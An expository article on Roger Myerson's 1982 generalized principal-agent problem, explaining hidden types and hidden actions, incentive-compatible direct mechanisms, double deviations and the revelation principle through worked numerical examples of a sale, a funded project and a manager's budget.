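# Myerson's 1982 Principal-Agent Problem: Hidden Types, Hidden Actions and the Linear Program That Solves It

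## Hidden knowledge and hidden effort, before 1982

In economics and game theory, a principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, depends on another, the agent, who knows something she doesn't or does something she cannot observe. Examples include an owner and the manager of her firm, a patient and her doctor, and an insurance company and a driver. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, attribute the problem to conflicting aims and information split between the parties, neither of which does much harm alone. If the agent had no secrets, the principal could write a contract that dictated his every move, even if their aims differed. An agent who shared her aims would use his private knowledge on her behalf.

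In 1982 the American economist Roger Myerson published a general version of the principal-agent problem, with any number of agents who may each have private information and make private decisions. He showed that the principal loses nothing by considering only plans under which every agent does best by reporting honestly and doing as she asks. If the number of possibilities is finite, she can find the best such plan by linear programming. Earlier work had mostly studied hidden knowledge and hidden action separately, and the two behave quite differently.

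### The terms, in a single sale

Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory, and a simple example of a sale introduces nearly all of it. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) imagined a seller with one object and one possible buyer. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller, and either $20 or $100 to the buyer. Each trader knows only his or her own value, which is the trader's *type*. In general, an agent's type is everything the agent privately knows that matters to anyone's payoff. Before they communicate, each trader thinks the other is equally likely to be of either type, and these probabilities are called *prior probabilities*. Similarly, an insurer who knows that one driver in ten is reckless, but not which ones, assigns each driver a prior probability of one in ten of being reckless.

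People in these models maximise *expected utility*, the sum of each outcome's value to them multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of $50. A risk-neutral person would be indifferent between the ticket and $50 in cash, while a risk-averse person would accept less than $50 for it. Both traders here are risk-neutral.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of plans, one for each person, such that nobody can gain by changing only his own plan. Everybody driving on the right is an example. A *Bayesian equilibrium* extends the idea to people with private types. Each person's plan specifies what to do for every type he might turn out to have, and each type does as well as he can on average, given what the others might know. A sealed-bid auction in which each bidder knows only what the lot is worth to himself is a game of this kind.

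Suppose a mediator asks both traders for their values and sets a price halfway between the two whenever the buyer's is higher. Honesty is not an equilibrium under this plan. If the buyer tells the truth, a seller who values the object at $0 and admits it will sell at $10 or $50 with equal chances, so he expects $30. If he claims $80, he sells only to the eager buyer, but at $90, so he expects $45. The mediator has to remove the gain from lying. In Myerson's best plan, when one trader reports being eager and the other reluctant, she cancels the sale one time in six and otherwise lets it go ahead at the reluctant trader's value. An eager trader then expects $33.33 whether he lies or not. The plan has a one-in-twelve chance of losing a worthwhile sale, and no plan that keeps the traders honest can lower that chance.

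The plan works only if the traders believe that the mediator will carry out the cancellations. Once she has heard both reports, she knows that the sale is worth making and wants to allow it. If the traders expect her to relent, the eager ones go back to lying. *Commitment* is the power to fix a rule in advance and keep to it, as a shop does when it promises refunds without questions. Myerson's principal has this power.

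A *linear program* is the problem of making a weighted sum of several quantities as large as possible while other weighted sums stay within limits. A workshop solves one when it divides its wood and working hours between tables and chairs. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recalled a much bigger one from his first job, at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. It had thousands of variables and was meant to guide investment across the company's factories. The factories' staff wanted to know which numbers to enter so that their own plans would be funded. The data were poor in any case, and after some months he advised the company to abandon the project. The program had constraints for production, investment and finance, but none for the motives of the people who supplied the figures. Myerson's program would consist largely of constraints of that kind.

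### A manager whose effort nobody can see

*Moral hazard* is the problem of getting agents to take the private decisions that a plan requires. The problem is old: Laffont and Martimort quote Adam Smith on French sharecroppers, who farmed with their landlord's cattle. The sharecroppers used the animals for carting instead whenever they could, because they kept all the profit from carting but had to share the profit from the crop with the landlord.

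Myerson's lecture includes a modern counterpart, a version of a textbook example by Jean Tirole. A project needs capital of 100 and returns 240 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. With good effort from the manager, it succeeds with probability 1/2. If he abuses his position, the probability falls to 1/4, but he gets private benefits worth 30. Good effort therefore makes the project worth 120 on average, 20 more than it costs. Abuse makes it worth 60 to the investors and 30 to the manager, a total of 90, which is 10 less than it costs. The investors, who are the principal, should put up the money only if they can get good effort. They can see whether the project succeeds, but they can't see the manager's effort.

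The manager owns assets worth A, less than the 100 he would need to go it alone, and he can pledge them. The worst the investors can do to him after a failure is to keep all of A, and keeping less would do nothing for his incentives. Let w be his net gain if the project succeeds, on top of getting his assets back. He prefers good effort to abuse when

(1/2)w − (1/2)A ≥ 30 + (1/4)w − (3/4)A.

The left side is what he expects from working well, and the right side is what he expects from abuse. Collecting terms gives (1/4)(w + A) ≥ 30, or w + A ≥ 120. Here w + A is how much more he has after success than after failure. Good effort raises the probability of success by 1/4, so this gap has to be at least four times the benefit he gives up. The investors want to pay as little as they can, so they set w = 120 − A.

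At that payment the manager expects to gain (1/2)(120 − A) − (1/2)A = 60 − A. If his assets, A, are below 60, he gains more than he needs to accept the job. Economists call this gain a *rent*. The investors can't reduce it, because any smaller reward would make abuse the better choice for him. The project creates 20, so the investors get 20 − (60 − A) = A − 40.

| Manager's assets | Payment on success | Manager's rent | Investors' expected profit |
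|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 60 | −40 |
| 20 | 100 | 40 | −20 |
| 40 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 20 |

Investors lose money on any manager who cannot put up at least 40. So a manager with less than that gets no funding for a good project, even though everyone involved can work out that the project is worth more than it costs.

Myerson also asked whether a harsher threat would help. Suppose the investors can punish a manager who fails, in a way that hurts him and enriches nobody. For a manager with assets A of less than 60, their best scheme pays 60 on success and, on failure, takes his assets and adds a punishment worth 60 − A. This eliminates his rent, but his pay now has to compensate him for the expected punishment, which benefits nobody. The investors' profit is A/2 − 10, so they still need a manager with assets of at least 20. These results assume that he can turn the job down,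 which economists express as a *participation constraint*. If he cannot refuse, the investors can take a manager who owns nothing, pay him nothing, threaten him with a punishment of 120 and collect the full 20. Myerson compares this with Soviet industrialisation, where the choice, on this reasoning, was between a privileged class of managers and forced labour.

### A manager whose ability nobody can see

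*Adverse selection* is the problem of getting agents to reveal their types honestly. Myerson turned the same project into an example of it by removing effort and the private benefit. Good managers succeed with probability 1/2 and bad ones with probability 1/4, and only the manager knows which type he is. The project costs 100 and is worth 120 under a good manager but only 60 under a bad one, so the investors would like to fund only good managers.

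Here the manager's lack of assets causes no difficulty. The investors ask him his type, fund him if he says he is good, and pay him only the normal reward for his time. A bad manager would gain nothing from running a project, so he has no reason to lie. Only good projects are funded, and the investors keep the whole surplus of 20 on each. With hidden effort, the same manager's lack of assets would have cost them 40.

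The investors can cheaply give a bad manager, who is otherwise indifferent between lying and telling the truth, a reason to be honest. Suppose they pay 3 to a manager who says he is bad, and 8 on success to one who says he is good. A good manager then expects 4 from honesty and 3 from lying, while a bad one expects 3 from honesty and 2 from lying. The investors can scale these payments down as far as they like, and both managers will still do better by being honest.

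Competition is a more serious threat to the scheme. If investors bid against each other for good managers until they only break even, a good manager without assets gets 40 on success, since the investors' expected return, half of the remaining 200, just covers the capital. A bad manager will then pose as a good one because he can expect to gain 10 by doing so. Myerson drew the general lesson from the two examples that owning property gives people a reason to work hard at what nobody can monitor, but also gives them something to lie about.

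Most employers face both problems at once and cannot solve them separately and then combine the answers. In the hidden-effort example, the owner solved the problem by paying a manager with no assets 120 for success. If the owner offers the same payment to managers of unknown ability, even one who succeeds only a quarter of the time expects to receive 30.

### What the 1970s had settled

By 1982 economists had good answers for several particular cases, the oldest of which was insurance. Kenneth Arrow brought the idea of moral hazard into economics from the insurance trade in 1963. According to Laffont and Martimort, Michael Spence and Richard Zeckhauser then studied contracts for insurers who cannot see how careful their customers are in 1971, and Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that competitive insurance markets are inefficient when customers know their own risks better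 than the insurers do.

The standard model of incentive pay was the one in Harris and Raviv (1979), in which an agent acts, chance also affects the results, and the agent and the principal divide them. Pay that varies with results motivates the agent but exposes him to risk, and a risk-averse agent wants compensation for bearing it. Holmström and Steven Shavell independently found in 1979 that pay should depend on an extra measurement if, and only if, it gives further information about what the agent did. Holmström illustrates this with burglary insurance. If precautions affect whether thieves break in but not how much damage they do, the customer should bear a fixed deductible and the insurer should cover the rest, however large. By the same logic, as the Nobel Prize's *Contract theory* (2016) explains, a manager's pay should follow her firm's share price relative to those of similar firms,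 which reduces the effect of luck on her pay.

Economists studying hidden knowledge had considered regulators who do not know a monopoly's costs. David Baron and Myerson found that such a regulator should allow a price above marginal cost, because this reduces the rent the firm earns from its private information. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) credits several authors, including Myerson, with working out in 1981 when the familiar forms of auction bring the seller the most revenue.

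A few models did contain both hidden ability and hidden effort. The best known is the income tax problem, which William Vickrey posed in 1945 and James Mirrlees solved in 1971. The government observes people's incomes but not their ability or effort. Since income depends only on these two, anyone who knew a person's ability could work out their effort from their income, which leaves only one unknown. This reduction doesn't work when luck also affects a manager's results, because the owner couldn't infer the manager's effort from the results even if she knew his ability.

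Economists also had a tool for searching among contracts. A principal could invent endless questionnaires, negotiations and bonus schemes, far too many to compare. The *revelation principle* makes the comparison unnecessary, because any equilibrium outcome of a complicated scheme can also be reached by a simpler one in which people honestly report their types. Allan Gibbard gave the first version in 1973, for schemes in which each person has one best report whatever the others do. Within a few years several economists, including Holmström and Myerson, had separately extended it to Bayesian equilibrium. Forges, Koessler and Salamanca (2024), in *Interacting mechanisms*, describe these as results for specific settings. In the basic version, people send in reports and the scheme fixes an outcome, with no private action afterwards.

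Myerson's stated aim in 1982, which Forges and her co-authors quote, was to formulate "the general principal-agent problem". His principal might be the owner of a corporation, who must make her own decisions and coordinate managers and employees, each with private knowledge and private choices. Myerson later noted in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* that this general problem includes ordinary games, games with private information and problems of collective choice as special cases. The two managers in his Nobel lecture also fit it, the first as an agent with only one possible type and the second as an agent with no hidden effort to choose.

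## How Myerson set up the problem

Myerson set out his general problem in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* (1982). The invented example below illustrates this abstract model. In it, the manager knows something the owner doesn't, and he also does something she can't see. Myerson treated these two difficulties separately in his Nobel lecture.

### An owner, a manager and a budget

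An owner can give her manager no budget, a small budget or a large budget for a project. The project is either good or poor, with probability 1/2 each, and only the manager knows which. He either spends the money on the project or diverts it to his own purposes, and the owner cannot observe which. In each cell of the table, the owner's payoff comes first and the manager's second.

| | Good project | Poor project |
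|---|---|---|
| No budget | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Small budget, applied | 4, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Small budget, diverted | −4, 1 | −4, 1 |
| Large budget, applied | 10, 4 | −2, 0 |
| Large budget, diverted | −10, 3 | −10, 3 |

An owner who knew the quality of the project and controlled the spending would put a large budget into a good project, earning 10, and a small budget into a poor one, earning 1, for an average of 5.5. Without that knowledge and control, she could give every project a small budget. The manager would always apply it to the project, and she would expect 2.5. If she gave every project a large budget, she would gain 10 from a good project and lose 10 on a poor one, where the manager would divert the money, so she would expect nothing.

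The manager's interests mostly match the owner's. With a small budget, he gets 2 from applying the money and 1 from diverting it, whether the project is good or poor. With a large budget and a good project, he gets 4 from applying it and 3 from diverting it. Their interests conflict only when a poor project gets a large budget, because he then gets 3 from diverting the money and nothing from applying it. That 3 is also more than the 2 he can get from a small budget, so he has a reason to describe a poor project as good.

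### The parts of the model

Myerson's model has one principal and n agents. Forges and colleagues restate it with the following objects.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| D₀ | The principal's enforceable decisions | No budget, small, large |
| Dᵢ | Agent i's private decisions | Apply, divert |
| Tᵢ | Agent i's possible types | Good project, poor project |
| p | The prior probability of each combination of types | 1/2 each |
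| v | The principal's utility | The first number in each cell |
| uᵢ | Agent i's utility | The second number in each cell |

Each set is finite and nonempty. Let d = (d₀, d₁, …, dₙ) list the decisions, one by the principal and one by each agent, and let t = (t₁, …, tₙ) list the agents' types. The utilities are v(d, t) and uᵢ(d, t). Each can depend on every decision and every type, so a salesman's payoff may depend on what the engineer knows about the product and on how carefully the accountant works.

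The prior p assigns a probability to each combination of types because the agents' types may be related. If two managers run shops in the same town, a manager who sees good trade will think it more likely that the other does too. Everyone starts from the same p and knows all the utility functions. In a later restatement, Myerson gave each agent separate beliefs, p₁ to pₙ, and listed no utility for the principal, but otherwise kept the same structure.

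None of these objects has to be a quantity. Kadan, Reny and Swinkels (2011), in *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems*, describe a salesperson who chooses how hard to work and which of three styles of sales pitch to use, and whose firm can reward him with cash, a promotion or both. Myerson's sets can include all of these possibilities, as long as there are finitely many. But Gan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agency*, point out that the abstract model loses some of the structure of particular problems. For example, one could not derive Holmström's fixed deductible for burglary insurance from D₀ and D₁ alone.

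### The order of events

The principal moves first by announcing a mechanism and committing to it. A mechanism consists of a set Rᵢ of reports that each agent i may send, a set Mᵢ of messages that each agent i may receive, and a rule γ. For every list of reports r, the rule gives the probability γ(d₀, m | r) that the principal takes decision d₀ and sends the list of messages m.

1. Chance draws the types, and each agent learns his own.
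2. Each agent privately sends a report.
3. The rule draws the principal's decision and the messages together, and each agent sees only his own message.
4. Each agent takes his private decision, and everyone receives the payoffs.

A report can be something other than a statement of type, such as a request for a budget. Suppose the owner invites the manager to request a small or a large budget. She always grants a small request, but grants a large one only with probability 3/5 and otherwise gives nothing. She sends no further message, so M₁ has one element. With a good project, the manager expects (3/5) × 4 = 2.4 from a large request and 2 from a small one, so he asks for the large budget and applies it if he gets it. With a poor project, a large request would give him (3/5) × 3 = 1.8, since he would divert the money, so he does better to ask for the small budget and apply it. The owner therefore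 expects 6 from a good project and 1 from a poor one, or 3.5 on average. That is 1 more than she would get by always giving the manager a small budget without asking.

In general, an agent's strategy has two parts. One gives the probability ρᵢ(rᵢ | tᵢ) that he sends report rᵢ when his type is tᵢ. The other gives the probability σᵢ(dᵢ | tᵢ, rᵢ, mᵢ) that he takes decision dᵢ, given his type, the report he sent and the message he received. Together with the mechanism, these strategies determine how likely each list of decisions is for each list of types:

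φ(d | t) = Σᵣ Σₘ [ρ₁(r₁ | t₁) × … × ρₙ(rₙ | tₙ)] × γ(d₀, m | r) × [σ₁(d₁ | t₁, r₁, m₁) × … × σₙ(dₙ | tₙ, rₙ, mₙ)].

The formula multiplies the probability of the reports, the probability of the principal's response to them and the probability of the agents' reactions, and sums over all the reports and messages that could lead to d. Economists call φ the *outcome* of the mechanism. The principal's expected utility is the average of v over types and decisions, Σₜ p(t) Σ_d φ(d | t) v(d, t). In the budget example, the outcome for a good project is a large budget, applied, with probability 3/5 and no budget with probability 2/5, and the outcome for a poor project is a small budget, applied, with certainty.

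Privacy in steps 2 and 3 matters when there are several agents. In the sale from Myerson's lecture, for example, the best plan keeps an eager seller honest only if he reports without knowing what the buyer said. If he first learned that the buyer was eager, he would get a certain sale at $50 by reporting honestly, but $80 with probability 5/6, or about $67 on average, by claiming to be reluctant. He would therefore lie, and the plan would fail.

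Myerson also allowed the principal to question the agents over several rounds, with each question depending on earlier answers. Some of these procedures would be very hard to write down. The next section explains why the principal can ignore them and use a *direct mechanism*, in which each agent reports a type (so Rᵢ = Tᵢ) and receives a recommended decision (so Mᵢ = Dᵢ).

### Wages, luck and the right to refuse

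A modeller can use the listed objects to express wages, output and the option to turn the job down, although none of these is on the list itself.

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, give an example in which an agent's work can bring the principal 0, 1 or 7. He chooses among three actions. The first costs him nothing and always brings her 0. The second costs him 1 and brings her 1 or 7 with equal probability. The third costs him 2 and brings her 1 with probability 1/6 and 7 with probability 5/6. The principal sees the result but not the action, so the payment she promises can depend only on the result.

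In Myerson's terms, the enforceable decision d₀ is the whole schedule of payments, which the principal chooses before the work begins. Each utility can be an average over the possible results, so luck doesn't have to be represented separately. Under a schedule that pays 0, 1 and 3 for the three results, the middle action brings the principal 4 on average and costs her 2 in pay, so she keeps 2. The agent receives 2 and bears a cost of 1, so he keeps 1. The following table gives these payoffs for each action under two schedules, again with the principal's first.

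| Payments for results of 0, 1 and 7 | Action costing 0 | Action costing 1 | Action costing 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 3.33, 0.67 |
| 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0 | 2.5, 0.5 | 3.5, 0.5 |

The agent chooses the middle action under the upper schedule. Under the lower one he is indifferent between the two costly actions. Dütting and colleagues follow the usual convention that an indifferent agent chooses the action the principal prefers. This gives her 3.5, the most she can get from any schedule. In Myerson's model she can recommend the action she prefers, and the agent has no reason to disobey.

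The averaging also works for risk-averse agents, as long as the modeller averages the utility of each payment and not the payment itself. It assumes that the agent acts before he learns anything about the result. If he could watch the first month's sales and then decide how hard to work, the problem would have several stages. A more immediate limit is that D₀ must be finite. If each of the three payments must be a whole number from 0 to 7, there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible schedules, which the model can handle in principle. If a payment can be any amount, D₀ is infinite and Myerson's 1982 assumptions no longer hold.

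The modeller gives an agent the right to refuse by adding "leave" to his private decisions. In Kadan and colleagues' model, an agent who leaves gets whatever he could get elsewhere, which may depend on his type, and the principal gets what she would get without him. The modeller then needs no separate participation constraint, because an agent who could do better elsewhere will leave. Dütting and colleagues don't need the extra decision, because their agent can always take the free action and nobody can fine him. The budget example doesn't need it either, because none of the manager's payoffs is below 0.

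The added decision lets the agent walk out once he knows his type, even after he has heard the principal's recommendation. If an agent instead has to sign up before he learns his type, as when a manager takes a job before seeing the projects, the principal has to make the job attractive only on average over the agent's possible types. The modeller has to impose that as a separate condition.

Kadan and colleagues also give a fire insurance example that uses all three devices. A homeowner knows how likely his house is to burn, and he can take precautions that the insurer can't see. The insurer's enforceable decision is a policy, meaning a premium and a benefit for each level of damage. The homeowner's private decision combines how careful to be with whether to buy the policy. If he declines it, he still has a house to protect, so his possible decisions include a separate refusal for each level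 of care.

### Special cases

Myerson's problem reduces to more familiar ones when one or more of the sets have only one element, so that there is no choice to make or no private information.

| Sets with one element | What remains | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Every Dᵢ | Pure adverse selection | The investors and the manager of unknown ability |
| Every Tᵢ | Pure moral hazard | The payment schedules above |
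| D₀ and every Tᵢ | An ordinary game | Drivers choosing a side of the road |
| D₀ only | A game with private information | A sealed-bid auction whose rules are already fixed |

In the budget example, the owner loses only when the manager can both lie about a poor project and divert the large budget that the lie brings him. Suppose first that she could prevent diversion, so that D₁ contained only "apply". She could ask the manager about the project's quality and offer a large budget for a good project and a small one for a poor project. He would tell the truth, because it would give him 2 rather than 0 with a poor project and 4 rather than 2 with a good one, and she would get the full 5.5. Now suppose instead that she knew the project's quality but could not prevent diversion. She could give the same budgets, the manager would apply the money each time, and she would again get 5.5.

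Economists draw the boundaries between these cases slightly differently. For Forges and colleagues, a problem has no moral hazard only if each agent has exactly one private decision available, so he has no right to refuse to take part. Kadan and colleagues call a problem pure adverse selection even when the agent can choose whether to take part.

When D₀ has one element, the principal controls only what she says. She can still have preferences about how the agents play, which v expresses. Myerson pointed out that if the agents also have no private information, his problem leads to Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium*, in which players follow private recommendations from a mediator. According to Forges and colleagues, the case in which agents do have types was implicit in the 1982 article. Economists developed it later.

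They also show how to fit into Myerson's setup *information design*, the problem of choosing what to tell people to influence them. A rating agency faces this problem when it decides how finely to grade bonds. In the model, one agent stands for nature. He knows the true state, makes no decision and doesn't care what happens, so he has no reason to lie. The other agents have no private information, and the principal chooses how the messages they receive depend on nature's report.

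### What the agent sees before he acts

In step 3 of the order of events, an agent sees only his own message, so he may not know the principal's decision when he makes his own. Later papers often change this without comment. Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, credit their model to Myerson but have the agent act after observing the principal's action. Gan and colleagues also have him respond to her decision, and when they restate Myerson's linear program, they let a dishonest agent pick his best action separately for each decision she might make, which he could do only if he had seen her decision.

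With a single agent and no randomness, the change makes no difference, because the agent knows the rule and his own report and can work out the principal's decision. The change matters when the rule is random or when her decision also depends on what other agents report.

Suppose the owner tosses a coin between a small and a large budget for any project the manager calls good, and gives a small budget for any project he calls poor. A manager with a poor project can get 2 by being honest. If he lies and sees the budget before he acts, he can apply a small budget to the project and get 2, or divert a large one and get 3. Lying gives him 2.5 on average, so he lies. If he must act before he sees the budget, he can't choose a different action for each size. Applying the money would give him 2 if the budget is small and 0 if it is large, and diverting it would give him 1 or 3, so he can expect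 at most 2 from lying, which is no more than he gets by being honest. Concealing the budget helps the owner here because it reduces what the manager can gain by lying.

Both arrangements occur in practice. A taxpayer files his return before he knows whether the tax office will audit him, but an employee normally reads his contract before he starts work. A manager who handles the money would usually see how much there is, though he might have to commit to suppliers before the owner releases it.

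Myerson's form can represent an agent who sees the principal's decision, if his private decision is a rule that says what he will do after each decision she might take. In the budget example, four rules matter: apply any budget, divert any budget, apply a small one and divert a large one, or divert a small one and apply a large one. (With no budget there is nothing to apply or divert.) The manager's utility from budget d₀ and rule f is his utility from d₀ and the action f(d₀). He loses nothing by choosing the rule in advance, because the best rule picks the action he would choose on seeing each budget. If an agent sees only part of the principal's decision, his rule can depend only on that part.

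The translation is exact, but it can make the problem enormous. With the 512 payment schedules and three actions above, the agent would have 3⁵¹² rules to choose from, a number with 245 digits. Gan and colleagues' version needs one probability for each combination of schedule and action, or 1,536 for each type.

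## Honest reports, obedient choices and the revelation principle

The owner's rule for budget requests earned her 3.5 on average, but another procedure might earn her more. Myerson showed that she only needs to compare direct mechanisms in which the manager does best by telling the truth and following her recommendation.

### Direct mechanisms and the incentive constraint

A direct mechanism is a function π, where π(d | t) is the probability that the principal takes d₀ and privately recommends d₁, …, dₙ when the agents report the types t.

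An agent can depart from the plan by reporting a false type, by taking a decision she did not recommend, or by doing both. Let rᵢ be the type he reports, and let δᵢ be his rule for reacting to recommendations, so that he takes the decision δᵢ(dᵢ) when she recommends dᵢ. He needs a rule because he may want to obey some recommendations and not others. If everyone else is honest and obedient, an agent whose true type is tᵢ expects

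Uᵢ(δᵢ, rᵢ | tᵢ) = Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) Σ π(d | t₋ᵢ, rᵢ) uᵢ(d₋ᵢ, δᵢ(dᵢ), t).

The first sum runs over t₋ᵢ, the types of the other agents, and the second over d. The symbol d₋ᵢ is every decision except agent i's. His report changes only how the mechanism responds, through π, so his payoff still depends on his true type, which is part of t.

In the definition that Forges and colleagues give, a direct mechanism is *incentive compatible* if

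Uᵢ(obey, tᵢ | tᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(δᵢ, rᵢ | tᵢ)

for every agent i, every true type tᵢ, every report rᵢ and every rule δᵢ. The manager in the budget example has two possible reports and four possible rules: obey, always apply the money, always divert it, or do the opposite of what the owner recommends. That makes eight combinations, one of which is honesty with obedience. The definition therefore imposes seven inequalities for each of his two types.

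### Lying and then disobeying

The owner's most tempting plan is to give a large budget to a project the manager calls good and a small one to a project he calls poor, and to recommend in both cases that he apply the money. If he reported honestly and followed the recommendation, she would expect the full 5.5. A manager with a poor project would get the following payoffs.

| | Applies the money | Diverts the money |
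|---|---|---|
| Says the project is poor (small budget) | 2 | 1 |
| Says the project is good (large budget) | 0 | 3 |

An owner who treated adverse selection and moral hazard as separate problems would run two tests. To test honesty, she would assume that the manager obeys and check whether he gains by lying. A manager with a poor project does not, because lying and then properly applying a large budget gives him 0, while honesty gives him 2. To test obedience, she would assume that he has told the truth and check whether he gains by diverting the money. He does not, because diverting a small budget gives him 1 instead of 2. A manager with a good project also passes both tests, because honesty and obedience give him 4 and nothing else gives him more than 3.

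The plan passes both tests but fails because a manager with a poor project can call it good, take the large budget and divert it, which gives him 3. Neither test covers this *double deviation*. An owner who adopted the plan would give every project a large budget and earn nothing on average. She would do better to give every project a small budget without asking about its quality.

This is why the definition compares honest obedience with every pair of a report and a rule. The separate tests are enough when the manager has only one possible type or one possible decision, since he can then cheat in only one way. When he has several of each, the owner has to work out which decision he would make after a false report.

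The owner's rule for budget requests, rewritten as a direct mechanism, gives the manager no reason to lie, disobey or do both. If he calls a project good, he has a 3/5 chance of a large budget. If he calls it poor, he gets the small one. She always recommends applying the money. With a poor project, he gets 2 from honesty and obedience, 1 from disobeying alone, 0 from lying alone and 1.8 from doing both. With a good project, he gets 2.4 from honesty and obedience and at most 2 from anything else. The owner loses some good projects because of the lottery, but it makes the large budget too uncertain to be worth lying for.

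### Why honest and obedient plans are enough

The rewriting worked because the manager's request already depended on his type in a predictable way. The *revelation principle* generalises this. For any mechanism and any Nash equilibrium of the game it creates for the agents, some incentive-compatible direct mechanism leads to the same outcome.

The proof constructs that mechanism. As before, let ρᵢ be agent i's reporting strategy in the old mechanism, γ the rule that turns reports into a decision and messages, and σᵢ his strategy for choosing a decision. A trusted mediator, who may be the principal herself, proceeds as follows.

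1. Each agent confidentially reports a type tᵢ to her.
2. For each agent, she draws the report that an agent of this type would have sent in the old mechanism, using the probabilities ρᵢ(rᵢ | tᵢ). If he would have lied, she lies on his behalf.
3. She applies the old rule γ to these reports, which gives her the principal's decision d₀ and a message mᵢ for each agent.
4. For each agent, she draws the decision he would have taken after that report and that message, using σᵢ(dᵢ | tᵢ, rᵢ, mᵢ). If he would have disobeyed, she works out how.
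5. The principal takes d₀, and the mediator privately recommends dᵢ to each agent.

If everyone is honest and obedient, each list of decisions is as likely as it was in the old equilibrium, so π(d | t) = φ(d | t). Nobody wants to cheat because, as Myerson put it, "nobody can gain by lying to himself or disobeying his own optimal strategy." Suppose an agent of type tᵢ could gain by reporting sᵢ and reacting with the rule δᵢ. In the old mechanism, he could have sent a report as if his type were sᵢ, worked out what an agent of that type would do after the message he received, and applied δᵢ to the answer. This would have given him the same payoff as cheating the mediator does, so he would have gained in the old mechanism too. That is impossible, because his old strategy was part of an equilibrium.

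The proof also depends on the mediator telling each agent only his recommended decision. In the old mechanism, an agent knew his report and his message. In the new one, he learns only the decision he would have based on them, so the recommendation doesn't let him do anything he couldn't already do. The same reasoning covers procedures with several rounds of questions, because the mediator can simulate the whole conversation.

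The new mechanism reproduces the original outcome even when that outcome is bad for the owner. Under the owner's failed plan, the manager calls every project good, applies the money if the project is good and diverts it if not. The equivalent honest mechanism gives every project a large budget, recommends applying the money to a good project and recommends diverting it from a poor one. The manager has no reason to lie or disobey, and the owner still expects to gain nothing. Obedience means only that the manager follows the mechanism's recommendation, which may be something the owner dislikes.

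Economists use the principle in a strong form and a weak one. The strong form says that the set of outcomes of all equilibria of all mechanisms is exactly the set of incentive-compatible direct mechanisms. The construction above proves one half of this, and the other half follows because an incentive-compatible direct mechanism is itself a mechanism, with honesty and obedience as one of its equilibria. The weak form is a corollary, which says that the best incentive-compatible direct mechanism gives the principal as much as she could get from any equilibrium of any mechanism. According to Forges and colleagues, Myerson's 1982 article states only the weak form, but his proof establishes the strong one. The difference matters when there is no principal choosing the best mechanism, for example when a game theorist wants to describe every outcome that could arise if players were allowed to talk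 through a mediator.

An owner can use the revelation principle without running a direct mechanism. Such mechanisms are rare in practice, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, which suggest using them to find the best outcome and then looking for a more familiar procedure that achieves it. For example, an owner who has found her best lottery over budgets can describe it to her manager as a rule about requests.

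### Dishonest traders and an honest plan

In his Nobel lecture, Myerson illustrated the principle with the sale described earlier, in which the object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer. The split-the-difference plan, which sets the price halfway between the two reported values, has equilibria, but all of them involve lying.

In one equilibrium, the seller always claims a value of $80 and the buyer is honest. An eager buyer, who values the object at $100, pays $90 and gains $10, whereas claiming $20 would lose her the sale. An eager seller, as before, does better against an honest buyer by claiming $80 than by being honest. In another equilibrium, the buyer always claims $20 and the seller is honest. In a third, each trader lies with probability 0.6 when eager. An eager seller then meets a buyer who claims $20 with probability 0.8. If he is honest he expects 0.8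 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = $18, and if he lies he expects 0.2 × 90 = $18, so he is willing to randomise.

For each equilibrium, the mediator can work out what happens for each pair of true values and announce that as her plan.

| Seller's and buyer's true values | Seller always claims $80 | Buyer always claims $20 | Each lies with probability 0.6 when eager |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 and $20 | No sale | Sale at $10 | Sale with probability 0.4, at $10 |
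| $0 and $100 | Sale at $90 | Sale at $10 | Sale with probability 0.64, at $50 on average |
| $80 and $100 | Sale at $90 | No sale | Sale with probability 0.4, at $90 |
| $80 and $20 | No sale | No sale | No sale |
| Chance of losing a worthwhile sale | 25% | 25% | 39% |

Honesty is an equilibrium of each of these three plans. In the last one, for instance, an eager seller who tells the truth expects half of 0.4 × 10 plus half of 0.64 × 50, which is $18. If he claims $80, he expects half of 0.4 × 90, which is also $18. The traders gain nothing by lying because the mediator's plan already includes the effects their lies would have had.

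None of the three plans is attractive, but the example strengthens the earlier result that the best plan that keeps the traders honest loses a worthwhile sale one time in twelve. A plan that lets the traders lie and corrects for it cannot do better, because by the revelation principle it has an honest equivalent with the same losses. Therefore no plan, in any equilibrium, can lose worthwhile sales less often than one time in twelve.

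### What the proof assumes about the agents

The mediator has to keep the agents' reports and her recommendations confidential. If agents could see each other's recommendations, they would know more than they did in the old mechanism, and some might gain by acting on that information. But *Private disclosures* notes that when a single uninformed principal makes all the decisions, only the agents' reports to her have to be private, and she can announce her response to everyone. If agents also make decisions, her messages to them may have to be private too.

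The agents' beliefs matter because each inequality is an average over what an agent expects of the others. The proof doesn't require the agents to share a prior, since each comparison uses only one agent's beliefs. But the designer has to know those beliefs, and a plan that exactly removes the gain from lying leaves her no room for error. In the best plan for the sale, an eager seller who thinks the buyer is eager with probability b expects 16.67(1 − b) + 50b from honesty and 66.67b from claiming $80. Honesty is at least as good as lying only if b is at most 1/2, and Myerson assumed it was exactly 1/2. A seller who puts the chance at 60% would lie, because he expects $40 from lying and $36.67 from honesty.

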